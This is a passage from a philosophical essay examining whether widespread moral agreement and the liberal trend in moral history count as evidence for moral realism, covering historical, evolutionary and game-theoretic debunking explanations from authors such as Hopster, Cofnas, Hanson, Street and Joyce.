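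The size of the coincidence depends on whether the nine changes were independent, just as the value of agreement among judges depends on whether they copied each other. If each issue had an even chance of moving in a liberal direction, and none affected the others, the probability of all nine doing so would be one in 512. If there was also a 20% chance that a single non-moral cause moved all nine the same way, with either direction equally likely, the probability of nine liberal changes would rise to about one in ten. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why Nichols asks anti-realists for an alternative explanation that covers the whole trend.

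### Norms that match our emotions

Nichols proposes instead that norms survive better when they forbid things that upset us. According to Metapsychology's review of his book *Sentimental Rules*, he thinks a typical judgement that an act is wrong needs both an emotional response and a theory of which acts are forbidden. People think tax evasion is forbidden, but it does not upset them much, so it does not feel especially wrong.

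Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, describes Nichols's finding that medieval etiquette rules against disgusting behaviour were much more likely to survive to the present than other etiquette rules. Other people's suffering also upsets us, so rules against causing it should have a similar advantage each time one generation teaches the next. Even a small advantage would produce a steady trend toward such rules over many generations, even if no one perceived a moral truth.

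Nichols's explanation works well for torture, cruel executions and the worst features of slavery. It works less well for women's suffrage or colonial rule, since seeing someone go without a vote isn't distressing. It explains why a norm lasts once people have it, but not where the norm came from. People presumably disliked the sight of suffering in the Middle Ages too, although crowds went to watch criminals being burned alive. Nichols therefore needs something else to explain why so much of the change came in the last few centuries.

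### Hopster on the historical record

Hopster tries to show that the changes were never independent. Opponents of slavery and of racism were often fighting the same practice. Movements for racial and for sexual equality in the United States borrowed each other's appeal to rights, even when they did not support each other. Countries also influenced one another by example, negotiation and force. Governments negotiated the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights together at the United Nations, soon after a war that had affected most of them, rather than each discovering human rights separately and then signing it.

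Hopster admits that this explains why the changes went in the same direction, but not why that direction was liberal. He attributes the liberal direction to conditions that many societies came to share. They grew richer, healthier and better educated, and they came to depend on trade with foreigners. If moral norms help people to cooperate, as many realists and anti-realists believe, societies with similar problems should arrive at similar norms. People who regularly deal with strangers of other races and religions have a practical use for the idea that everyone counts.

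Hopster makes his best case with slavery. People had argued against it long before the abolitionists succeeded, so the arguments alone can't explain the timing. Drawing on Nigel Pleasants's work, Hopster says that abolitionists succeeded only once the market economy offered wage labour as a competitive alternative. Huemer had called a link between industry and abolition speculative. Pleasants's historical evidence makes it less so, though it does not show that industry would have been enough without the moral argument. In *Moral Teleology*, Sauer likewise objects that people have long been able to reason but became liberal only recently. He prefers a theory that the medieval church's marriage rules broke up large kin groups, and that people who could no longer rely on their relatives learned to cooperate with strangers.

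A realist can accept that economic conditions determined when people became willing to listen to moral arguments, since it is easier to see that a practice is wrong when one no longer depends on it. But the more these conditions explain the spread of liberal values, the less moral insight adds to the explanation.

Hopster also needs to explain the role of moral argument. Huemer argues that logic alone can't show that outsiders matter as much as members of one's own tribe. Someone has to see that the difference between them is morally irrelevant, which Huemer takes to be an intuition of a moral truth. Hopster answers that people dislike inconsistency. A dog owner who condemns dog fighting but eats factory-farmed meat will feel some pressure to find a relevant difference or change her mind. This explains why people revise their views, but Hopster concedes that they could equally restore consistency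 by caring about fewer beings. He needs historical experience, such as Europe's experience of Nazi rule, to explain why people mostly came to care about more beings instead.

Hopster's claim that anti-realism also explains moral decline better is less convincing. He says that it can account for both convergence and divergence, while realists have to say that the Nazis, for example, were badly biased. But an explanation that would fit either outcome gets little support from the one that occurred. He is more convincing when he predicts that a society's values will shift as previously excluded groups join the moral discussion, because this prediction is definite and fits the recent history of slavery, racism and sexism. It also fits a realist view on which excluded people notice injustices that others miss. It fits less easily with a realist view on which a few unusually perceptive thinkers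 lead the way. Hopster observes that the people who pushed for change were mostly interest groups demanding their due.

### Self-interest and sympathy

Cofnas explains the spread of liberal values mainly by self-interest, and he starts much further back, with nomadic foragers. Anthropologists have found no such groups that let one grown man give orders to another, and all of them share the meat of large animals. He thinks our ancestors once lived under dominant males, as chimpanzees do, until the weaker men joined forces to stop anyone from dominating them. Farming later supported populations too large to manage without leaders, and hierarchical states with armies destroyed or absorbed the foragers. In his view, liberal norms within a group are therefore old, and most people have always liked them because they would rather not be bullied. People demanded these norms again whenever they had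 enough power.

If this is right, the long-run trend is closer to a U-shape than the steady rise Huemer describes. Huemer could reply that foragers were only partly liberal. Women usually had less political influence than men, and neighbouring groups were often at war. In one survey of such societies, war caused between 8% and 59% of male deaths.

Self-interest explains why people demand rights for themselves, but not why others grant them. Cofnas adds three causes. First, people sympathise with those they live among. Second, one group's success encourages others. In Massachusetts, for example, an enslaved woman known as Bett heard a public reading of the new constitution, which declared all men free and equal, and successfully sued for her freedom. Third, as states become better at keeping order, people get used to peace and grow more sensitive to violence.

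The last point weakens Huemer's evidence. Archaeologists found signs of violent injury on 13.4% of pre-Columbian hunter-gatherer skeletons but only 2.7% of those from the Inca, Aztec and Maya states, which had effective governments but were not liberal. The American murder rate has halved since the 1990s, and nobody thinks Americans disapproved less of murder before then. A Yanomamö warrior in the Amazon told an anthropologist that his people were tired of fighting but couldn't trust their enemies to stop. Falling rates of murder and war may therefore show that people became better at achieving the peace they had always wanted.

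Self-interest also predicts where liberalism will stop. The American colonists demanded equality from the British but kept their slaves. Huemer would say that they could only partly overcome the biases of their culture, like Locke, who defended religious toleration but denied it to atheists. That is possible, but it doesn't explain why they stopped where equality would have cost them money. Self-interest also predicts opposition to foreign aid, which takes up less than 1% of the United States federal budget. In a 2017 survey that Cofnas cites, 57% of likely American voters thought this was too much and 6% thought it was too little.

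The hardest cases for Cofnas to explain are those in which people help others who can't repay them or fight back, such as animals. He attributes this help to sympathy, which some realists think is a way of perceiving moral facts. Colin Marshall argues that when we feel sympathy for a slave, we perceive the wrongness of slavery. Cofnas answers that sympathy evolved because it benefited relatives and exchange partners, and that realists need to show why it would also reveal moral truth.

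Other realists could accept most of Cofnas's history. In 1986 Peter Railton, who identifies moral facts with facts about what serves people's interests, predicted an uneven trend towards including the interests of any group able to organise. Marcus Arvan goes further and bases a form of realism on self-interest itself. This kind of realism doesn't require moral truths to be fully independent of human attitudes, so it isn't the view Huemer defends. Still, because of it, evidence that self-interest caused the spread of liberal values counts against only some kinds of realism. Cofnas claims only that convergence alone favours neither side.

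### Wealth, and change without convergence

The economist Robin Hanson proposes wealth as a simpler common cause. In *Testing Moral Progress*, a response to Huemer, he reports that one of the two main factors on which national values differ is closely tied to wealth. Richer countries score higher on it, scores rise as countries grow richer, and an unusual jump in wealth brings an unusual jump in the score. He says this factor accounts for "an awful lot" of the value choices Huemer wants to explain.

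Huemer rejected wealth as an explanation for the spread of liberal values because the aristocrats of the past were rich and secure yet oppressed everyone else. He also saw no reason why evolution would have prepared people to become liberal in prosperous societies, which hardly existed until recently. Hanson replies that what is true of rich societies need not be true of rich people. Rich people save more than their poorer neighbours, but rich societies don't save more than poor ones. Within a country, people with these liberal values are no richer than average. He also thinks wealth could make societies more liberal even if evolution didn't select for that effect. He guesses that wealth reduces the fear that made foragers accept the values of farming societies, but he doesn't insist on this explanation.

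Hanson's argument is weakest on causation. It relies mainly on the general rule that wealth causes other things more than they cause it, but liberal institutions may well make countries richer. Wealth could also spread liberal values by giving people the education and time to reach moral insights. People in richer countries know more physics too, and that doesn't show that there are no physical facts.

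Hanson also argues that the trend is too steady to be learning. If you expect tomorrow's evidence to make you more confident, you should already be more confident today. A rational person's confidence should therefore move up and down unpredictably, in what statisticians call a random walk. This is correct from the learner's own point of view, but it doesn't rule out a trend towards the truth. Take someone who is 50% confident in a claim and hears from a judge who is right 60% of the time. Her confidence will go to either 60% or 40%, and she expects it to average 50%. But if the claim is true, the judge will probably endorse it, and the average is

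$$0.6 \times 60\% + 0.4 \times 40\% = 52\%$$

So a rational learner's confidence in a true claim will rise on average, but with many reversals. Huemer's reformers also aren't ideal reasoners. If people can move only a short distance from the views around them, they will respond too slowly to good arguments, which can produce a steady trend.

His remark that "What we've seen is change, not convergence" is harder to answer. If one country rises from 2 to 5 on a scale of liberal values while another rises from 6 to 9, both have changed but they are as far apart as before. States' positions on slavery have converged since 1850, when some countries had abolished it and others had not. But if nearly all ancient states accepted slavery, then states have gone from one consensus to the opposite one, which should worry anyone who treats consensus as a sign of truth.

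Sauer goes further and denies that moral views converged at all, because he thinks that people have always shared the same basic values and that most apparent disagreement is superficial. But many widely shared rules protect only insiders, and the liberal trend is largely a change in who counts as an insider. Societies used to disagree more about this, and calling that disagreement superficial doesn't explain why it shrank.

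### Democracy since 2005

Huemer used data up to 2010 and wrote that democracy "appears poised to take over the globe", but so far it hasn't done so. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest figures from Varieties of Democracy, a project in which scholars and country experts rate political institutions. At the end of 2025 there were 87 democracies and 92 autocracies, so about half of all countries are still democracies, as in Huemer's account. But 44 countries were becoming more autocratic, up from 12 in 2005, and only 18 were becoming more democratic. According to Democracy Without Borders, the previous year's edition counted 45 countries becoming more autocratic and 19 becoming more democratic.

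The size of democracy's decline depends on the measure. The average country has fallen back to its 1995 level. When countries are weighted by population, which gives a few large ones such as India and China great influence, the average is back to its 1978 level. The share of people living in autocracies has risen from 50% to 74% since 2005. In Western Europe and North America, the level of democracy for the average citizen is the lowest in more than fifty years, mainly because of the United States.

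What a reversal shows depends on its cause and on whether values have changed along with institutions. The table lists what each explanation predicts about values.

| Explanation of the trend | If countries became much poorer or less safe | If countries stayed rich and safe but governments became less free |
|---|---|---|
| Moral insight | Fear causes lapses, but people keep most of what they have learned | Values go on becoming more liberal, perhaps more slowly if governments silence reformers |
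| Norms backed by emotion | Bans on cruelty outlast rules that stir little feeling | Little change |
| Social conditions and consistency | Values change to suit the new conditions, and forced labour might find defenders again | Values change if fewer groups can take part in moral debate |
| Self-interest and sympathy | Majorities still want protection for themselves but care less about minorities and foreigners | Most people want the same protections as before but have less power to secure them |
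| National wealth | Values become less liberal as incomes fall | Little change |

The recent decline in democracy mostly tests the last column, at least in the West. The United States is far richer than it was in 1965, yet Nord and colleagues put its democracy back at that year's level. If its institutions reflect its people's values, this is evidence against wealth as the whole explanation. It is also some evidence against Huemer, because anyone who counts the spread of democracy in favour of realism has to count its retreat against realism. The effect should be small, since he expects moral learning to take centuries and twenty years of decline have not undone two hundred years of democratic growth. A retreat lasting generations in rich, educated countries would be much more damaging, because his reformers should be most effective there.

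But a ruler can weaken courts and newspapers without changing what most people believe. The index rates elections, civil liberties and limits on government. It does not measure whether people now approve of slavery or think women should lose the vote, so it can't show that they have become less liberal in Huemer's sense. On Cofnas's account, institutions could decline a long way just because the people who want protection have lost power.

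Torture of political opponents has worsened substantially in 33 countries, while the quality of elections has declined in 22. If norms against cruelty were especially durable, one would expect the reverse, although governments often torture in secret and against their citizens' wishes. Of the 44 countries becoming more autocratic, 32 have increased censorship of the media and 30 have increased repression of civil society. Hopster's account predicts that values in those countries will change as fewer groups are heard, whereas Huemer's predicts that people there will mostly keep their liberal beliefs. Repeating the same moral survey questions there over the next few decades could help decide between the two accounts.

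## Evolutionary explanations of shared moral beliefs

Natural selection may explain some moral beliefs that people seem to hold everywhere, such as that parents should look after their children and that one should return favours. These beliefs are probably much older than liberal values, which spread far too fast for genetic change to explain. If selection would have led nearly everyone to the older beliefs whether or not they were true, the fact that nearly everyone holds them is hardly evidence that they are true.

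### Caring for children and returning favours

The best-known argument of this kind comes from the philosopher Sharon Street in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She lists six judgements that are common across cultures and asks why people don't make the opposite ones. For instance, people think that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that being treated kindly is a reason to be kind in return. Creatures that put strangers first and repaid kindness with harm would have left few descendants.

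Biologists explain the preference for one's own children by *kin selection*. A gene can spread by making its carrier help relatives, because relatives often have the same gene. According to a rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed, a tendency to help spreads if

$$rb > c$$

Here *c* is the number of expected offspring the helper loses by helping, *b* is the number the recipient gains, and *r* is roughly the chance that the two share a given gene by descent. For a parent and child, *r* is one half, so a tendency to help that reduces the parent's expected offspring by one will spread if it increases the child's by more than two. Between strangers *r* is close to zero, so hardly any benefit would be large enough for the tendency to spread.

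Returning favours needs another explanation, because people also do this for non-relatives. Robert Trivers's theory of *reciprocal altruism* is that individuals can gain more by exchanging favours repeatedly than by cheating. Suppose the giver of a favour loses 1 unit and the receiver gains 3. Two people who do each other a favour every day each gain 2 units a day, or 20 after ten days. Someone who accepts the first favour and never returns it gains 3 and then gets no more help. The theory works only if the same individuals meet often and remember who cheated them.

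Street thinks our ancestors inherited simple tendencies to feel that a situation calls for some response, like a bird's urge to feed its chicks. Chimpanzees, for example, seem to feel some pull to help others who have groomed them or shared food with them. These tendencies are simpler than the belief that one ought to return favours, which Street doesn't think anyone inherits. Whether a person holds that belief probably depends much more on culture and upbringing than on genes. Reflective moral judgement came later, and people can use it to reject what they feel inclined to do. Street claims only that if the basic tendencies had been very different, our considered judgements would have been different too.

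She admits that this explanation is speculative and warns against assuming that every common trait is an adaptation. Culture could also produce much the same judgements, since a society that neglected its babies would not last long. But recent work on the evolution of morality supports the general idea. As Koon (2021) notes in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, this work suggests that the moral sense evolved chiefly to promote cooperation within small tribes.

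### Darwin's hive-bees

If members of a species agree about morality because of the way they live, members of a species that lived differently might agree on something else. In *The Descent of Man*, Darwin thought that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect was about as well developed as ours. It would remember when a brief impulse such as hunger had overcome a more lasting social instinct, and the memory would trouble it. Once it had language, the opinion of its community would guide it too.

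However, Darwin did not expect every such animal to have the same conscience. If humans grew up in exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried females would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. He believed that natural selection had produced the bees' hatred of close relatives, just as it had largely produced parental affection in other animals.

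If a bee ethnographer visited 60 hives and found approval of killing one's brothers in every one, she would have found wider agreement than Curry and colleagues found for any of their seven values. A bee philosopher could then make both common-consent arguments, one for the duty to kill brothers and one for moral truths in general. Anyone who thinks the philosopher would be wrong about the duty has to explain why human agreement about parental duty is better evidence than the bees' agreement.

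The philosopher Henry Sidgwick, a contemporary of Darwin's, replied that a "superior bee" would "aspire to a milder solution" to the problem of population. Darwin doubted that the bee's solution would be any milder, because he believed that many human societies had dealt with the same problem partly by killing infant girls.

A realist could also say that the bees are right. Duties depend on circumstances, and perhaps someone who lived as bees do should kill her brothers. When the writer Frances Power Cobbe complained that the example turned social duty upside down, Darwin answered that the bees' instincts had evolved for the good of their community. So bees and humans might share the principle that one should serve one's community, and differ only about what this requires. But selection would probably produce something like that principle in any highly social animal, so finding it in both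 species would be only weak evidence that it is true.

### Street's dilemma and Joyce's version

Street aims her argument at realism about all values, including moral ones. It has five steps:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous indirect influence on what people value.
2. A realist has to say either that this influence has no relation to the independent truths about value or that it has one.
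3. If there is no relation, our value judgements are probably mostly false, because it would be an extraordinary coincidence if selection had happened to push us towards the truth.
4. If there is a relation, it must be that our ancestors reproduced more successfully because they could grasp these truths. That is a poor scientific explanation.
5. So realism leads either to scepticism or to bad science.

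She compares the third step to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat could reach Bermuda, but only by luck.

The fourth step compares two explanations. On the *tracking account*, people came to believe that parents have a duty to their children because this is true and knowing such truths was useful. Derek Parfit similarly suggested that humans may have been selected for responding to reasons, as cheetahs were for speed. On Street's own *adaptive link account*, the belief was useful because it got people to look after their children. It connected a situation to a helpful response, as a reflex makes someone pull their hand from a hot surface.

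Street thinks the adaptive link account is clearly better than the tracking account. It is simpler, because it doesn't rely on moral truths. It is also clearer about how the belief helped. An animal that can't detect predators gets eaten, but most animals lose nothing by failing to detect very low-frequency radio waves. It is hard to see how failing to detect a moral truth would have harmed anyone. Finally, the adaptive link account explains more. People everywhere tend to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group, which many of us now think is wrong. If it is wrong, the tracking account can't explain this tendency as the result of detecting a moral truth. The adaptive link account can still explain it, because members of one's own group were more likely to be relatives or to return help.

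Realists have disputed this. Artiga (2015) argues in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* that the three main objections to the tracking account are flawed. Naturalists, who identify moral facts with natural facts, can also say that our ancestors had good reason to track those facts. Street replies that naturalists must then explain how we know *which* natural facts are the moral ones. If the answer depends on what we value, she doesn't count the view as realist, and if it doesn't, her dilemma arises again.

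Richard Joyce's version, in *The Evolution of Morality*, concerns the capacity to make moral judgements rather than their content. He argues that people evolved to think in moral terms because doing so helped them, and that this explanation doesn't require any moral judgement to be true. By contrast, we can't explain why it was useful to subtract correctly without assuming that arithmetic is true. If three lions are chasing you and two give up, believing that one is still chasing you is useful because three minus two really is one.

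Joyce also imagines discovering that someone once slipped you a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo. This wouldn't show that he won, but you should stop trusting the belief until you have checked it. Street concludes from her argument that moral truths depend on our attitudes, in which case it is no coincidence that our values and the truth are similar. Joyce instead concluded that we have no grounds for holding moral beliefs or for rejecting them. In a later book, he used the unreliability of moral intuitions to help argue that there are no moral facts. Jaquet (2025) finds this argument unpersuasive in *Some Concerns about Richard Joyce’s Morality*.

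Critics have mostly questioned the step from these origins to scepticism. Sinclair points out in *Belief pills and the possibility of moral epistemology* that being able to explain moral judgements without mentioning their truth does not show that they are unjustified. If we had checked the belief about Napoleon in a history book, the pill would no longer matter much.

### Why the weaker conclusion is enough

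Street and Joyce conclude that, if realism is true, our moral beliefs are unjustified. Even if they are wrong, a common-consent argument can still fail, because agreement on those beliefs may add no support for realism. This is a much weaker conclusion, and someone could accept it and still be sure that parents have duties to their children.

Prescott-Couch, following Brian Leiter, makes a related distinction between two styles of debunking. An explanatory argument uses the history of a belief to show that we don't need a certain kind of entity to explain it, which is evidence that no such entities exist. An off-track argument shows that the belief came from a process that doesn't lead to truth, and so is unjustified. The weaker conclusion, that moral agreement isn't evidence for moral facts, needs only the first step of an explanatory argument, which is to show that moral facts play no part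 in explaining why people agree. Moral facts might still exist, and we might have other evidence for them.

The general common-consent argument relies on the tracking account to explain the beliefs that Street discusses. If the adaptive link account explains those beliefs better, agreement on them does not support the argument, whether or not the rest of her dilemma works.

The argument for parental duty fails less completely. Suppose there is a 90% chance that selection alone would have made nearly everyone believe in the duty, whether or not it existed. Suppose also that otherwise nearly everyone would believe in it with a probability of 0.6 if it existed and 0.2 if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is then

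$$\frac{0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.6}{0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.96}{0.92} \approx 1.04$$

Someone who was undecided about the duty should now be 51% confident in it. Someone who was already 90% confident, perhaps from thinking about how helpless a newborn is, should stay at about 90%. So a person can be justified in a belief that everyone shares even if the agreement itself provides little of the justification. An evolved disposition is a shared source of belief, and the calculation for the ten judges showed how little the number of people who agree matters when their beliefs have a shared source.

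The calculation requires only that we be unsure whether parents have duties. Many realists would object that basic moral truths are necessary, so it makes no sense to ask what people would believe if parents had no duties. But a large number is also either necessarily prime or necessarily not, and we can still ask how likely a cheap calculator would be to display "prime" if the number weren't prime. If the calculator displays "prime" for every number, its answer is no evidence that this one is prime.

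### Correcting our values by reflection

Perhaps reflection can correct for evolution's influence on our moral beliefs. People have been thinking about morality for thousands of years and have rejected much of what they feel inclined to do. Street accepts that reflection has had a large influence, but she denies that this solves the problem for realists. She compares reflection to cleaning something with dirty tools, because we test each value judgement against other value judgements that selection has also influenced.

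This comparison may be too pessimistic. People have often made precise instruments with cruder ones, and we correct one sense with another even though both evolved. If our moral errors point in different directions, testing judgements against each other could remove some of them. However, we usually discover that an instrument is inaccurate when a bridge sags or a prediction fails. Comparing moral judgements with each other tests their consistency, but a consistent set of moral beliefs can still be entirely wrong. For example, a bee who reflected on her moral beliefs might only become more consistent about killing her brothers.

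Even if the reply works, it doesn't help much with the agreement that the ethnographic surveys found. Reflection has mostly led people to extend concern beyond their own group, and societies differ most about such concern. Approval of helping relatives is nearly universal, but most people presumably acquired it without much reflection. A realist who relies on reflection should care about what reflective people come to agree on, which brings back the disputes about convergence.

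### Third-factor replies

A *third-factor reply* takes the first horn of the dilemma. It grants that moral truths did not cause our moral beliefs but denies that the match between them is a coincidence, because some third thing explains both the truths and the beliefs. David Enoch assumes that survival, or whatever else evolution "aims" at, is at least somewhat good, and he suggests that its value is this third thing. Selection pushed our ancestors to approve of what helped them survive, and since survival is good, many of the things they approved of really were good.

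In his version, Erik Wielenberg assumes that any creature with certain mental abilities has rights. A creature needs those same abilities to believe it has rights, so any creature that believes this will be correct.

Both replies start from a moral claim. As the philosopher Katia Vavova notes in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, Street argues in a separate manuscript that such assumptions are "trivially question-begging", because the truth of our moral beliefs is what is in doubt. In Enoch's defence, his assumption is modest, hardly anyone rejects it, and every argument has to assume something.

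But the bees could make the same assumption. If survival is good, and killing brothers helps the hive survive, their belief that the killing is right should be roughly correct too. A realist could accept this, since she could accept that the bees' circumstances make the killing right. If she doesn't, she has to admit that a belief can help a species survive and still be badly wrong. Hostility to outsiders raises the same problem for human beings. In *Three Challenges to Moral Realism*, Horn (2014) develops a general strategy for avoiding both horns of Street's dilemma. But he argues that it still does not explain how we could know objective moral truths, given so much evolutionary influence.

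The outcome of this dispute hardly matters for common-consent arguments. The general argument relies on the claim that people hold moral beliefs because those beliefs are true, and Enoch and Wielenberg explain the beliefs without it. They also assume a moral truth at the start, while the general argument is supposed to persuade someone who doubts that there are any. In the case of parental duty, someone who accepts that survival is good can see directly that it is good to keep children alive, without asking how many other people think so.

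### Setting aside every moral belief at once

Vavova asks what a debunker is entitled to demand. She distinguishes two ways to argue from evolutionary influence on our moral beliefs to the conclusion that we can't rationally keep them.

The first debunking argument relies on the principle that you can't rationally keep a belief if you have no good reason to think it true. This seems plausible when a hypnotist has made someone believe that Hayes was the twentieth American president. But debunkers add that a good reason can't assume any of the beliefs in question, which for them include all our moral beliefs. Vavova applies the same standard to perception. If we set aside everything we have learned through our senses, we have no good reason left to trust them, and no reason to believe in evolution either. So the principle leads to scepticism about nearly everything, with or without the evolutionary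 evidence.

The second, more modest way requires the debunker to give us a good reason to think that our moral beliefs are *mistaken*. We know which beliefs were useful to our ancestors, but Vavova argues that the debunker can't show that these differ from the true ones without some idea of what is morally true. If we may rely on our moral beliefs for this, many of the useful ones, such as that pain is bad, will also seem true. Without relying on them, we can't tell whether the useful beliefs differ from the true ones.

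This is a good reply to anyone who thinks evolution shows that our moral beliefs are mostly false. But it doesn't rescue the general common-consent argument, which is meant to work for someone with no opinion on whether there are moral truths. Such a person has already set aside her moral beliefs, as the debunker asks, so she can't say whether evolved beliefs are mostly true or mostly false. Agreement on them therefore gives her no reason to move in either direction, which is all the weaker conclusion requires.

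The comparison with perception also has a limit. We have to mention lions to explain why people can see them, so several people's agreement that a lion is nearby is excellent evidence that one is. But if Street is right, we can explain why people believe in parental duty without mentioning the duty.

### Disagreeing with communities that might have existed

Street points out how many other outlooks we could have evolved and says that realists need to have won a kind of lottery. If *n* people all disagree with each other, and none has better evidence than the rest, each has at most a 1-in-*n* chance of being right. *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?* (Dogramaci 2021, *Ergo*) argues that this reasoning applies to our possible counterparts only if they really would disagree with us, a premise that debunkers rely on but seldom state or defend.

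A bee who calls killing her brothers a "duty" contradicts us only if she means by "duty" what we mean. Dogramaci considers theories of meaning on which, within limits, the correct interpretation of a creature's beliefs is the one that makes as many of them true as possible. On such a theory, the bee might be talking about something else, perhaps what keeps a hive going, and be right about it. Creatures who seem to disagree about duty could then all be right. Dogramaci thinks our history might even guarantee that our moral concepts apply to most of the things we apply them to, and he regards this as a defence of realism.

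He is right that intuition alone can't settle whether the bee disagrees with us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related problem for arguments that need only the possibility of deep moral disagreement. Unless their defenders want to be anti-realists about everything, they must explain how we know that such disagreement is possible in ethics but not in other subjects.

Street, however, doesn't count a view as realist if our actual attitudes fix what "good" refers to. If another community's attitudes fix a different meaning for its word, the two are talking past each other, and neither can accuse the other of a mistake. Dogramaci would answer that torturing a pig for pleasure is still wrong, whatever anyone thinks. If he is right, widespread moral agreement could be a good guide to moral truth. But it would be just as good a guide for the bees, and because its reliability would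 come from how moral words get their meaning, it wouldn't show that people had detected something independent of what they tend to approve of.

The weaker conclusion doesn't depend on whether any community could have disagreed with us. Suppose selection would lead every intelligent species to believe in parental duty, so that no community that might have evolved would disagree. Universal agreement still wouldn't be evidence for such a duty if selection would produce the belief even without one.

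### From evolution to history

Evolution does not explain very well why people changed their minds about slavery, so Hopster (2018), in *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism*, advises debunkers to use other kinds of history too. If a realist shows that selection did not produce some moral belief, it doesn't follow that moral truth did.

A later version of Street's dilemma replaces evolution with contingent influences in general, including upbringing, fashion, prejudice and loyalty to one's group. If these influences have no connection with moral truth, they have almost certainly led us astray. If they are connected with it, a realist like Huemer has to explain how they lead people to facts that have no effects on anything. Such an explanation would be hard to test, because a reformer who has grasped a moral truth may look just like one who is sincerely mistaken. The claim that trade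 makes countries more peaceful is easier to test, because we can use it to predict where peace is likely to follow.

This version is less vulnerable than Street's to third-factor replies. Human beings share one evolutionary history, so a single fact, such as the value of survival, might connect what they evolved to believe with what is true. But cultures can come to believe almost anything, and it is hard to think of one fact that would connect all of those beliefs with the truth.

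If "contingent" means only that history could have gone differently, a lot of scientific knowledge is contingent too, since people might never have invented the telescope. But if it means that an influence has no reliable connection with moral truth, then anyone who says that such influences shaped our moral beliefs is assuming most of what they want to prove.

Historical accidents explain convergence better than they explain long-standing agreement, as do the rhetoric and coercion that Hassan describes. If cultures can come to believe almost anything, it is surprising that nearly all of them approve of helping relatives. To explain this agreement, a critic of the common-consent argument who appeals to historical accident would also need to appeal to evolution, or to some need that all societies share.

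### What other species could show

We may believe in parental duty partly because of an accident of ancestry, or most intelligent social animals with helpless young might come to believe in something similar. Whales have traits of both kinds. Their tails lie flat because they descend from land mammals, although a fish's upright tail also works well. Their streamlined shape, however, evolved separately in whales and fish because other shapes are slow in water. Biologists call this *convergent evolution*, and belief in parental duty may have a similar explanation.

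The second possibility makes our moral beliefs less arbitrary, which seems to help realism, but convergence is evidence only for what we need to explain it. Eyes evolved separately in octopuses and in vertebrates, and we can't explain why without mentioning light. Darwin noted that some starfish, spiders and earwigs show parental affection or something like it, and we can explain this by the fact that it helps more of their young survive. Finding parental care in more species would strengthen this evolutionary explanation without giving us any reason to include a moral duty in it.

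The table lists some possible findings and how each would bear on the dispute.

| Finding | The evolutionary explanation | Human agreement as evidence of moral truth |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees have a tendency that humans also have | Some support, though both species may simply have inherited it from a common ancestor | Little change |
| Distantly related animals have the tendency when they live as we do, and close relatives lack it when they don't | Strong support | Weaker |
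| Animals that live in much the same way have very different tendencies | Selection left room for accidents of ancestry | Weaker, because our agreement may reflect only our ancestry |
| Nearly all humans share a moral belief that did not help our ancestors and is not a by-product of something that did | Less support | Stronger |

Some evidence of the second kind already exists. Male lions often kill cubs that are not their own, and Street notes that the mothers soon accept these males as mates. She thinks that if we had evolved to live like lions, we would judge such killings very differently. But lions don't make moral judgements, so their behaviour can show only how basic tendencies vary with a way of life, not what an animal would conclude if it could think about those tendencies.

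Realists would most like to find a case for the last row. Concern for distant strangers is a doubtful candidate. People disagree about how much they owe to strangers, and although it is hard to see how such concern helped anyone's ancestors, it could be a by-product of sympathy that evolved within small groups.

The most direct test would be to study a species that could reason as well as we do but lived very differently. Sidgwick's remark about the superior bee is in effect a prediction about such a species. If reflective bees gradually came to think it wrong to kill their brothers, even though the killing still benefited the hive, that would be much better evidence for realism than any survey of human societies. If they only found cleverer justifications for the killing, Darwin's doubts would look well founded.

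## Social-function explanations of shared moral beliefs

Shared problems, as well as natural selection, could lead people everywhere to the same rules. Every society has to bring up children, divide food and stop quarrels from turning into feuds, and perhaps only a few rules do this well. If people copy neighbours who are doing well and drop rules that cause trouble, isolated societies could arrive at similar moral codes without sharing an instinct for any of them. A moral rule would then be widely accepted because it helps the people who live by it. Locke gave an explanation of this kind when he said that even robbers keep faith with one another. Researchers can use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, to check when such an explanation works.

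### How a norm of returning favours spreads

Suppose two farmers can help each other with the harvest. As in the earlier example of exchanging favours, the helper loses 1 unit and the farmer who is helped gains 3. The table shows what one farmer gains from a single harvest.

| | The neighbour helps | The neighbour stays at home |
|---|---|---|
| The farmer helps | 2 | −1 |
| The farmer stays at home | 3 | 0 |

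Whatever the neighbour does, the farmer gains 1 more by staying at home. But if both stay at home they get nothing, when each could have gained 2. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

The outcome changes if the farmers are likely to meet again. Suppose that after each harvest there is a 90% chance of another one together, which makes ten harvests on average. Some farmers follow a norm of reciprocity, helping at the first harvest and then doing whatever the other farmer did at the previous one. The rest never help. Two reciprocators each gain 2 per harvest, or 20 in total on average. A reciprocator who meets a non-helper loses 1 and then stops helping, so the non-helper gains 3 only once. Two non-helpers gain nothing.

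If a share *x* of the farmers are reciprocators and partners meet at random, a reciprocator gains on average

$$20x - (1-x) = 21x - 1$$

and a non-helper gains 3*x*. Reciprocators do better as soon as *x* is more than 1/18, or about 6%. If farmers tend to copy whoever is doing well, the norm will then spread to nearly everyone. Below 6% it dies out, although a few families who deal mostly with each other could get it started.

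| Chance of meeting again | Average number of meetings | Share of reciprocators needed before the norm spreads |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 6% |
| 50% | 2 | 50% |
| 20% | 1.25 | It can't spread |

On a social-function explanation, how fast a norm of returning favours spreads depends on how much people lose by doing favours, how much they gain by receiving them, and how likely they are to meet again. It doesn't depend on whether people really ought to return favours. Suppose two valleys are alike in all these respects, but the duty to return favours exists in only one. The norm would spread equally fast in both, so a visitor couldn't tell from people's agreement which valley had the duty.

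The same payoffs can drive out a rule that might be morally better. If all the farmers help unconditionally, each gains 20 on average, but a newcomer who never helps gains 30. Others will copy him, and the generous rule will disappear, even if morality requires unconditional generosity.

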